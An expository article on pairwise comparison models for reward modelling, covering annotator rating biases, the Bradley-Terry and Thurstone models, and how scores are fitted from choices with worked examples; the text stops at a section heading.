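# Pairwise comparison models for learning human preferences in reward modelling

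## Reward models and the human judgements they learn from

A reward model takes a user's question to an AI system and one possible answer, and returns a single number that predicts how much people would like that answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

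Developers fit reward models to human judgements. People read answers and either grade them one at a time or pick the better of two. Researchers disagree about which kind of judgement to collect and how much the resulting numbers mean.

### The parts and how they fit together

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is the text the model writes back. An annotator is a person who judges responses, usually for pay and through a contractor. Prompts, responses and judgements together make up preference data. To build a reward model, developers often take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number, the response's score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where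 a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

Training starts from a model that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers. Annotators judge responses from such a model, and developers fit a reward model to the judgements. Then the policy, which is the model being trained, generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats with fresh prompts. Without a limit, it would steer the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, KL is a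 standard measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams rarely go through this process only once; they keep updating the preference data and the reward model.

Reward models replace direct human scoring of the policy's responses mostly because of cost. Reinforcement learning needs a great many scores, and according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a reward model supplies them with far less human input. Even so, human data is expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts a fairly small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

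Some tasks need no annotators, since a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Others still need human judgement because no program can check the result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a story is engaging. Its dataset, from the chip company NVIDIA, holds 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Developers can also replace annotators with another language model, known as an AI judge. This is much cheaper, but AI judges have their own biases. GPT-4, for instance, tends to prefer its own responses.

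### One pair of responses, three kinds of judgement

An earlier NVIDIA dataset is useful because annotators judged the same responses in more than one way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from the annotators' instructions. The prompt is a request to describe photosynthesis and explain how light intensity affects it and how plants have adapted. Both responses are correct and cover much the same ground, but Response 1 lays out the process in two numbered stages and gives low light and high light a bullet point each, while Response 2 uses three short paragraphs.

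| Kind of judgement | Question to the annotator | Entry in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | Response 1: 4. Response 2: 4 |
| Plain comparison | Which response is better? | Response 1 |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and by how much? | Response 1, slightly better |

The "slightly better" verdict comes from the instructions, where the reason given is that Response 1 has better style and formatting and a few more facts. The two ratings are invented for illustration, using a scale in Lambert's book on which 4 means "correct, clear, and useful" and 5 means also notably helpful. An annotator could reasonably give both responses a 4 and still prefer one of them.

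This happens in the real data too. Where two responses had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons may well pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale, but part of the 45.5% could be chance. Annotators could not declare a tie, and three who tossed coins between the two "slightly better" options would all agree a quarter of the time. The researchers also kept only the three most similar judgements of up to five, which makes agreement even more likely.

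A plain comparison does not record how much better one response is than the other. In Liu and colleagues' running example, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference instructions, a correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one, but a set of plain comparisons records this pair the same way as the photosynthesis pair, with one response chosen and one rejected. The chosen response may also be incorrect since, as Lambert points out, the annotator picks the least bad response when all of them are wrong.

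### What the numbers can mean

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by what one can legitimately do with their numbers. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal. The runner in first place beat the runner in second, but we can't tell from the places alone by how much. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 15 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 25, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero point is arbitrary.

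A 1–5 rating conveys only an order, although its evenly spaced numbers make it look like an interval scale. This matters when ratings are averaged. Suppose two annotators both give response A a 4, while one gives response B a 3 and the other gives it a 5. Both responses average 4. If the top grade is relabelled 7 instead of 5, the order of the grades doesn't change, but B's average rises to 5 while A's stays at 4. Whether the responses tie therefore depends on the spacing of the labels, which nobody measured. Many behavioural scientists average such grades anyway, arguing that the true steps are probably similar in size. This assumption about people may often be good enough.

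Graded comparisons have the same weakness. Both NVIDIA datasets code "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign when Response 1 is better, and the researchers average the three closest grades. Because the coding has no zero, the two "slightly better" options are two units apart, while all other neighbouring options are one unit apart.

Different groups of annotators may also use the same words differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that annotators from the vendor Scale AI tended to rate one response clearly "better", whereas those from a second vendor, Translated, tended to give ratings near the middle of the scale. The vendors may have trained their annotators to rate differently. But Translated's annotators also worked on different prompts, which were possibly easier and so had responses closer in quality. The data are not enough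 to separate the two explanations.

### From choices to score gaps

A single comparison shows which response an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. Many comparisons of the same two responses give a measure of strength, because we can count how often each response wins. If 75 out of 100 annotators choose Response 1, the odds in its favour are 75 to 25, or 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.1. An even split gives log-odds of 0, and a majority for Response 2 gives a negative number. Log-odds are a convenient scale for scores because they can take any real value, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

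The logistic function goes the other way, from log-odds z back to a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Reward modelling mostly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's score minus the second's. Applying the logistic function to this difference gives the predicted share of choices that favour the first response.

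| Score gap | Odds for the higher-scoring response | Probability that an annotator chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95% |

Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The effect on the probability shrinks as the gap widens. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7.

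A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons identify only differences between scores. Scores of 7 and 6 predict the same choices as scores of −2 and −3, since the gap is 1 in both cases, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, though, the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, and simple choices produce an interval scale, which had to be assumed when using ratings.

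### Two senses of "bias"

The scores can still be wrong for two reasons. The first is annotator bias, a systematic influence on judgements from something other than the quality being judged, such as a response's length or its position on the screen. The second is estimation error, the difference between a fitted quantity and its true value. Estimation error includes what statisticians call the "bias" of an estimate, which is its average error over many repeated samples. This kind of bias can arise even when every annotator is fair.

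Annotator bias may be present in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response read later may make a stronger impression. This would be a position effect, a tendency to choose by position regardless of quality. They also suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators rated Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%. This fits the stronger-models explanation but doesn't rule out a position effect, because annotators saw both responses when rating them. Showing each pair in both orders would be a better test.

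Even when every annotator judges fairly, a small sample can cause estimation error. Suppose 60% of all annotators would choose Response 1, so the true score gap is about 0.4. If a developer asks ten of them and five choose each response, the fitted gap is 0. The observed share typically differs from the true share by about 15 percentage points with ten annotators, and by about 1.5 with 1,000.

More data does not correct annotator bias. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a consistent preference for familiar formats can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with the effect of that preference added to each response's score. Suppose response A has a true quality of 1.0, and response B has a true quality of 0.6 but gets a bonus of 0.7 for its familiar layout. B's fitted score is 1.3, so it outranks A. A million more comparisons would give a very precise estimate of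 B's lead of 0.3, but they would not show that the lead comes from the layout.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) use "bias" in another sense, to mean the amount by which an individual annotator's evaluation of a response differs from the response's true value. They assume that these differences favour neither response on average, so the differences are noise in the terms used above.

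### Four views

Some researchers argue that ratings have no fixed unit, so developers should collect only comparisons and derive the scale from a comparison model. Others would keep graded judgements, because ratings and strengths of preference contain information that a plain choice omits. Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the scores matters, since a reward model that ranks responses correctly can identify the best one regardless of the gaps between its scores. Xing argues that, in general, giving each response a single score does not fit people's choices, because the gaps those choices imply between responses A and B and between B and C need not add up to the gap between A and C. When they don't, no set of single scores can reproduce all three gaps.

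## The case that ratings have no absolute meaning

If one annotator rates a response 3 out of 5 and another rates a different response 4, the second response may be better, or the second annotator may be more generous. The case for collecting only comparisons starts from this ambiguity. A rating depends on the annotator as well as the response. In a comparison, the same annotator judges both responses, so much of the annotator's influence cancels out.

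### What goes into a rating

A simple model makes the argument precise. Write the rating that annotator i gives to response j as

rating_ij = a_i + b_i · q_j + e_ij

Here q_j is the quality of the response, which in this model is the same for every annotator. The offset a_i raises or lowers all of an annotator's ratings by the same amount, so a severe annotator has a low offset. The positive slope b_i is how many points the annotator adds for each extra unit of quality. The noise e_ij covers everything else, such as lapses of attention, and averages to zero.

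If quality runs from 0 to 4, an annotator with an offset of 1 and a slope of 1 gives ratings from 1 to 5, while one with an offset of 3 and a slope of 0.5 gives ratings only from 3 to 5. A rating of 4 then corresponds to a quality of 3 for the first annotator and 2 for the second.

More ratings don't solve the problem if the two annotators never rate the same response. If we added one unit to the quality of everything the second annotator rated and lowered that annotator's offset by 0.5, the model would predict the same ratings. Quality becomes identifiable only if the annotators rate some of the same responses, or if the developer assumes something about who received which responses.

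Real annotators may differ by more than an offset and a slope. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers who rate from 0 to 1, where the first reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to the second's 0.1 and 0.9. No straight line converts one scale to the other, because a line through those two points would turn the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, which is above the maximum rating.

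### How much annotators differ

Exam marking shows how much annotators can differ in severity. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, studied an English exam in China whose organisers distributed 67,500 essays at random among 88 trained annotators. Each annotator marked well over a thousand essays on average, so fair and equally strict annotators should have given nearly the same average mark. The actual averages ranged from 7.71 to 10.22 out of 20. Such differences are common. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* cites 18 studies that found some annotators to be substantially more severe or lenient than others.

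Differences in how leniently people rate also appear in data from AI research. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed OpenAI data in which 15 annotators rated news summaries from 1 to 7. Three annotators were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.

Clear instructions may not be enough to give ratings a fixed meaning. The organisers of NIPS 2016, a machine-learning conference, asked reviewers to rate a paper 3 or higher only if they thought it was in the top 30% of submissions. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that nearly 60% of the ratings were 3 or higher, so the ratings did not mean what the instructions said. This generosity would not change the order of the papers if all reviewers shared it equally.

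Annotators also differ in how much of the scale they use. One of the 15 in the OpenAI data kept mostly to the middle. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that annotators who rated the same translations from 0 to 100 used the range very differently. This affects averages, because annotators who spread their ratings widely have more influence. Suppose one annotator rates two responses 2 and 6, while a more cautious one, who prefers the first response, rates them 5 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 4.5, which matches the first annotator's preference.

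The offset can also drift while an annotator works. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people labelled tweets in randomly ordered batches of 50. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet "hate speech" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it "offensive language". These effects are small, and the researchers could not establish whether fatigue caused them. Bigger shifts can happen between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one annotator called 5.6% of recent items from research papers annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, with a steady rate within each batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, so what they had learned may have influenced the annotator.

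Finally, ratings depend on what the annotator has just seen. In the Chinese exam, an essay received about 0.59 points more if four of the annotator's previous nine essays had high marks than if only one did. Psychologists call it assimilation when a rating moves towards the ones before it. A spell of leniency could produce a similar pattern, but the mark would still depend on when the annotator read the essay.

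The opposite effect, contrast, also occurs. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving texts lower subjectivity ratings after a run of very subjective ones. Both effects can operate at once. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people rated a face 0.21 points higher for each point above average they had given the previous face, but lower the more attractive the previous face itself was.

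### When averages reverse the order

Differences in annotators' severity can change which response ranks highest. Suppose a severe annotator rates responses A and B, and a lenient one rates B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe annotator | 3 | 2 | – |
| Lenient annotator | – | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

The severe annotator prefers A to B and the lenient annotator prefers B to C, which implies the order A, B, C. The average ratings reverse this order because only the lenient annotator rated C and only the severe one rated A. A reward model that learned to predict these averages would score C, the worst response, highest.

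Both annotators rated response B, so we can use it to see what went wrong. If their slopes are equal and there is no noise, the lenient annotator's offset is 3 points higher. Subtracting 3 from the lenient ratings gives B a 2, which matches the severe annotator's rating, and gives C a 1, so A is ahead with 3.

Nobody compared A with C directly, so the order A, B, C also depends on the two annotators judging by the same criteria. If the severe annotator cares about accuracy and the lenient one about style, their preferences may reveal little about how A compares with C. Assigning annotators at random would reduce the original problem, because with enough annotators per response, each response would get a similar mix of severe and lenient ones. With only two or three, the mix can easily be uneven.

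### Why a comparison cancels the offset

Now let one annotator look at A and B together. Suppose that the annotator forms an impression of each response in the same way as when rating, and chooses the one with the better impression. The difference between the two impressions is

(a_i + b_i · q_A + e_iA) − (a_i + b_i · q_B + e_iB) = b_i · (q_A − q_B) + (e_iA − e_iB)

The offset a_i cancels. The slope remains, but because it is positive, it cannot change which response is ahead. It affects only how easily noise can reverse the order. The relationship doesn't have to be linear. As long as an annotator always forms a higher impression of a better response, the order of the impressions is right.

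Slow drift in an annotator's offset cancels too, provided that the annotator judges both responses at the same time. Collecting ratings and turning them into comparisons afterwards may therefore not be enough. If an annotator rates A in the morning and B in the afternoon, the difference between the ratings still includes any change in the offset between those times.

The idea dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to build a scale for things with no obvious unit, such as the quality of handwriting or children's drawings. The method only requires that people can judge one specimen to have "more" or "less" of an attribute than another. Thurstone observed that people sometimes change their minds about the same pair, and he used the proportion of judgements each way to work out how far apart the two specimens are. His formula, given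 in the next section, treats the variation in people's impressions as normally distributed.

Thurstone's scale, like Bradley-Terry scores, has no natural zero. Thurstone also anticipated the argument about offsets, writing that someone in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in one handwriting specimen but will see more in the other for the same reason. The more the two impressions rise and fall together, the less the difference between them varies.

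Thurstone's law applies first to one person who judges each pair many times. To extend it to a group, he had to assume that its members were not divided by prejudices for or against particular features of the items. The case for comparisons still depends on a similar assumption when developers pool many annotators' choices.

### Comparisons in early reward modelling

Ninety years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't compare the two. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training a policy to get high scores from it. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human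 time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) says it used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to rate them consistently, especially in the robot tasks. The paper presents this as the researchers' experience and reports no experiment that measured it.

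They did, however, test training a reward model on numbers instead of comparisons. They replaced the human annotators with an oracle, a program with access to the true reward in each task. In one condition the oracle compared clips. In the other it gave the true total reward for each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, which the paper calls continuous control. On the Atari games the two methods often performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

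The true totals did worse even though they contain all the information in the comparisons and more. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the size of the rewards varied so much in the robot tasks that the totals were hard to predict. Squared error gives large numbers a lot of weight. If a clip's true total is 200, a prediction that is 10% too low adds 400 to the squared error, whereas swapping the predictions for two clips worth 1 and 2 adds only 2. In the Atari games, the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, which removed this difficulty.

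The experiment therefore shows that the scale of rewards can make numbers hard to learn from. It is not evidence that human ratings are inconsistent, because severity, tiredness and the previous clip did not affect the oracle's ratings. The robot result also does not carry over easily to ratings of chatbot responses, because a scale from 1 to 5 has no huge values. In this respect, such ratings are closer to the Atari games, where comparisons had no consistent advantage.

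### Putting annotators on a common scale

Defenders of ratings can accept that raw numbers mean different things to different annotators and still try to correct for it. A common method is to standardise each annotator's ratings. From every rating x, the researcher subtracts the annotator's average μ and divides by σ, the standard deviation, which measures how widely that annotator's ratings vary:

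z = (x − μ) / σ

In the example with A, B and C, the severe annotator's average is 2.5 and the lenient annotator's is 4.5. Both standard deviations are 0.5. A's standardised rating is 1 and C's is −1, while B gets −1 from one annotator and 1 from the other, an average of 0. The method recovers the order A, B, C.

Standardising each annotator's ratings works only if the annotators received responses of similar quality. An annotator who received only excellent responses would have a high average, just as a lenient annotator would, and standardising would remove the evidence that the responses were excellent. Knowles and Lo therefore stress the importance of calibration sets, which are items that every annotator rates. These matter particularly when annotators rate whole documents, because one annotator's batch may then contain translations from only a few systems.

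Corrections can also fail because there is too little data. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' ratings was "significantly harmful". Each reviewer at such a conference rates only a few papers, so an estimate of that reviewer's offset or slope can be far off.

Standardising also doesn't remove short-term changes in how a worker rates. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that translations received higher ratings after a good translation than after a bad one. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, even though the researchers had standardised each worker's ratings. Averaging the ratings of 15 workers reduced it only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order.

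A better-defined scale and more training may prevent some of the differences between annotators. In *Consistent Human Evaluation*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) asked annotators of translations to focus on whether the meaning was the same, and also calibrated ratings across languages. Ratings became more consistent in studies that covered up to 14 language pairs. Among the trained annotators in the Chinese exam, differences in severity accounted for 1.6% of the variance in marks, compared with 52% for differences between essays. Neither explained the remaining 46% or so, and comparisons would not automatically remove it. Still, developers who hire annotators for short projects may see larger differences in severity than a well-run exam does.

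Educational researchers use more elaborate corrections. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each item's quality and each annotator's severity together, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains how it puts them on one scale. The model needs enough overlap between annotators to connect their ratings, just as B connected the two annotators above. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that such models usually assume the order of the items doesn't affect an annotator's severity. Some versions allow severity to drift, including the one in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*.

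Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a many-facet model to the OpenAI summaries. Among the AI systems, T5, a language model that had not learned from human feedback, had the highest average rating. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. This supports the complaint about raw ratings, but also suggests that they can be corrected. The new ranking is tentative, and the researchers call their work a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each system separately, after failing to estimate a version that included the systems as a factor, so the systems' positions relative to one another may be unreliable.

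Wang and Shah go further and prove that ratings can contain useful information even when nothing is known about the annotators' scales, except that each annotator rates better items higher. Suppose A is better than B, and a strict reviewer would rate them 3 and 2, while a lenient reviewer would rate them 5 and 4. Each reviewer sees only one of the items, assigned at random. If the strict reviewer gets A, B leads 4 to 3. If the lenient reviewer gets A, A leads 5 to 2. The lead is bigger when the better item is ahead, and Wang and Shah show that this holds for any pair of such reviewers. They therefore pick the higher-rated item with a probability that grows with the gap between the ratings. One version of their rule would be right 56% of the time in this example, where rankings would not help because each reviewer has only one item to rank.

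This result disproves the claim that only the order of an annotator's ratings can be informative. But the problem is much easier when a developer can show both responses to the same annotator. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks from their argument, because workers' ratings in those tasks may contradict their own rankings, and rankings are often faster to collect.

### Context effects in comparisons

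Comparisons cancel only influences that affect both responses equally. A position effect remains because it favours one response, and a preference for long responses remains whenever A and B differ in length.

Each response can also change how the other one looks. Thurstone pointed out that an unusually good specimen may make the one it is compared with seem worse, which exaggerates the difference between them. This need not change which one wins, but it can distort a scale based on how often each one wins. Thurstone expected the effect to be slight for complex things such as handwriting.

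Choices can depend on earlier choices too. Mathur and colleagues examined a task in which workers read about two events and chose which had happened first. Among workers who didn't give the same answer every time, the odds of choosing an answer were about 40% lower if the worker had just given that answer. Workers may have expected the answers to alternate, much as gamblers expect a run of reds to end. Mathur and colleagues recommend showing the items to each worker in a different random order, so that these effects average out across workers.

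## How the Bradley-Terry model turns choices into scores

Comparisons give a developer a list of winners and losers, but a reward model has to return numbers. The Bradley-Terry model gets from one to the other by assuming how often one item beats another. Every item i has a positive strength π_i, and the probability that an annotator prefers i to j is

p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

An item with strength 6 beats an item with strength 2 in 6 out of every 8 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, which is the ratio of the strengths. Taking logarithms gives the form introduced earlier:

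log-odds of i beating j = λ_i − λ_j, where λ_i = ln π_i

An item's score λ_i is the logarithm of its strength. Strengths of 6 and 2 correspond to scores of 1.79 and 0.69, and the gap of 1.10 is the logarithm of 3, the ratio of the strengths. Strengths and scores give the same predictions. Strengths are easier to work with by hand, while scores suit reward models because a neural network can output any real number.

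### From chess to taste tests

The formula comes from chess. In the 1920s, tournament organisers usually had all players meet each other equally often and ranked them by games won, as the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo noted at the start of *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation, 2001). He proposed the model for tournaments where counting wins is unfair because some players have had more games or weaker opponents. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, recounts that Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. The winner, Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote to Zermelo that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before.

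Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. Bradley had come to the subject through tests of taste and smell. Bradley (1982) writes in *Paired Comparisons* that comparisons are useful in these tests because taste and smell have no natural measuring scale and people judge them more easily a few samples at a time.

Zermelo simply stated the formula, and Bradley and Terry reached it by extending the case of two items. Later researchers showed that several quite different assumptions lead to it.

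### Odds that multiply along a chain

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, begin their survey of these assumptions with a rule that the statistician Irving Good proposed in 1955. If the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B, and 2 to 1 that B beats C, then they should be 6 to 1 that A beats C:

odds(A : C) = odds(A : B) × odds(B : C)

Good's rule is enough to derive the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose we choose any item R as a reference and define the strength π_i of every other item i as its odds of beating R. By the rule, the odds that i beats j are odds(i : R) × odds(R : j). The first factor is π_i and the second is 1/π_j, so the odds are π_i / π_j, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

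One argument for the rule starts with a case where nobody can compare A with C directly. We compare each of them with B instead, and count A as the winner if A beats B and B beats C. C wins if C beats B and B beats A, and we ignore every other combination. With the odds above, A wins 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of these trials and C wins 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, so A's odds are again 6 to 1. Thomas Jech, who made this argument in 1983, thought it established the only correct way to compare teams that had not all played each other. Hamilton and colleagues find that "a little bold". The argument gives a sensible result for an indirect comparison, but people who see A and C side by side may notice things they missed when comparing each with B. Real choices can break the rule, which is why Xing objects to single scores.

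The psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, published in 1959, covers choices among any number of options. It implies that removing an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the others. Suppose that people who see A, B and C together choose them with probabilities 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If we remove C, A and B keep their ratio of 3 to 1, so people choose A 75% of the time. In general, the probability of choosing option i from a set is its strength π_i divided by the sum of the strengths in the set, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model.

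The axiom is doubtful when options resemble one another. Adding a near-copy of A would probably take many choices from A and few from B, which would change the ratio of A's choices to B's. Luce himself expected complex choices to depend on how people group the options while deciding. This problem matters less when annotators see only two responses than when they rank several.

### Noise in people's impressions

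Another derivation continues from Thurstone's idea that impressions vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose an annotator's impression of response i is its score plus some random noise, λ_i + e_i, and the annotator picks the response that makes the better impression. Response i wins when

λ_i + e_i > λ_j + e_j, or equivalently e_j − e_i < λ_i − λ_j

The probability of choosing i is therefore F(λ_i − λ_j), where F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than x. The shape of F depends on how the noise is distributed. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, gives the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal spread has a logistic distribution, so F is the logistic function σ and p_ij = σ(λ_i − λ_j).

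Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological interpretation of this choice from Thompson and Singh (1967). If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it will be approximately normally distributed. If it is the largest of them, it will approximately follow a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. An annotator who judges a response by its most striking feature may be closer to the second case, but this is speculation, and ordinary data can hardly settle it.

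The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models are hard to tell apart because their predictions are so close. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 85.7% of the time, and Thurstone-Mosteller predicts 86.5%. Detecting this difference would take thousands of comparisons. The predictions differ more for very uneven pairs. If A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time each, C beats A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley-Terry, but only about once in 2,000 under Thurstone-Mosteller.

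### Finding the scores that fit best

Suppose annotators have compared three responses to the same prompt, with these results:

| Pair | Result | Share won by the first response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30–10 | 75% |
| B and C | 20–10 | 67% |
| A and C | 30–5 | 86% |

The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and the choices are independent, the probability of the results is

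L = product over all i and j of [π_i / (π_i + π_j)]^(w_ij)

It is easier to maximise the logarithm of L. Write W_i for the total number of comparisons that i won, and n_ij for the number of times annotators compared i with j. Then

ln L = Σ_i W_i ln π_i − Σ_(i<j) n_ij ln(π_i + π_j)

The individual results w_ij no longer appear, so the fitted strengths depend only on the total wins W_i and how often each pair met. Here A won 60 comparisons, B won 30 and C won 15.

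At the maximum, the slope of ln L with respect to each strength is zero, which gives

W_i = Σ_j n_ij · π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for item i, so the best strengths make every item's predicted total match its actual total. Strengths in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1 do this. The model predicts that A wins 40 × 6/8 = 30 comparisons against B and 35 × 6/7 = 30 against C, for a total of 60. It predicts 10 + 20 = 30 wins for B and 5 + 10 = 15 for C. The scores are 1.79, 0.69 and 0.

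In this example the model also fits every pair exactly, because the odds of 3, 2 and 6 obey Good's rule. We could not have known this from the totals alone. Suppose A had beaten B 25–15, B and C had split their comparisons 15–15, and A had beaten C 35–0. The totals would still be 60, 30 and 15, so the fitted strengths would still be 6 : 2 : 1. But the model would predict that B beats C two thirds of the time, even though annotators chose each equally often.

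Bradley describes a test for catching such failures, which compares the actual wins in each pair with the predicted ones. Chance alone would produce a mismatch as large as the one in the altered results less than once in 1,000 samples. Bradley also applies the test to 372 real comparisons of four versions of a product and finds a mismatch no larger than chance would typically produce. The tasters never compared versions 3 and 4, but the fitted strengths imply version 3 would win 62% of the time.

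In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer tests well. When it fitted poorly, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and that characteristic may have influenced choices only when that product was in the pair. The same might happen with chatbot responses, for example if only one contains a joke or a refusal.

The Bradley-Terry model is the only model of its kind in which win totals suffice to estimate the scores, a result that Hamilton and colleagues credit to Bühlmann and Huber (1963). They also show that, of all the sets of probabilities that match the win totals, the model gives the set with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and in this sense adds as little as possible to the totals. This is a good argument for those who already think totals are the right summary, as many sports leagues do, but it is less persuasive for preference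 data, where the results of particular pairs may matter.

### The iterative update

With three items and such tidy numbers we can guess the strengths. Usually there is no formula for the solution, so Zermelo found it by repeated correction. Rearranging the condition above gives

new π_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

The calculation starts with all three strengths equal to 1. Response A has 60 wins, and the sum is 40/2 + 35/2 = 37.5, so its new strength is 60 / 37.5 = 1.60. For B the calculation is 30 / 35 = 0.86, and for C it is 15 / 32.5 = 0.46. Each later row comes from putting the previous row's strengths back into the formula.

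| Pass | A | B | C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 3.5 : 1.9 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 4.8 : 2.0 : 1 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 5.3 : 2.0 : 1 |

Further passes bring the ratio as close to 6 : 2 : 1 as we like. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains why the method works. Each pass maximises a simpler function that touches ln L at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else, so raising the simpler function also raises ln L. As a function of the scores, ln L has at most one peak, so the passes cannot get stuck on a lower one. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that if a peak exists, the method reaches it from any starting point, but can be slow.

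Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a much faster version by grouping the terms differently:

new π_i = Σ_j [w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (π_i + π_j)]

In simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took about 1,270 passes on average and Newman's took 12. In the example above, one pass of Newman's formula gives 5.3 : 2.2 : 1 if we use each new strength as soon as we calculate it.

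Statistical software can also fit the model as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each comparison becomes a row of data with +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, and the fitted coefficients are the scores.

### Where the spacing comes from

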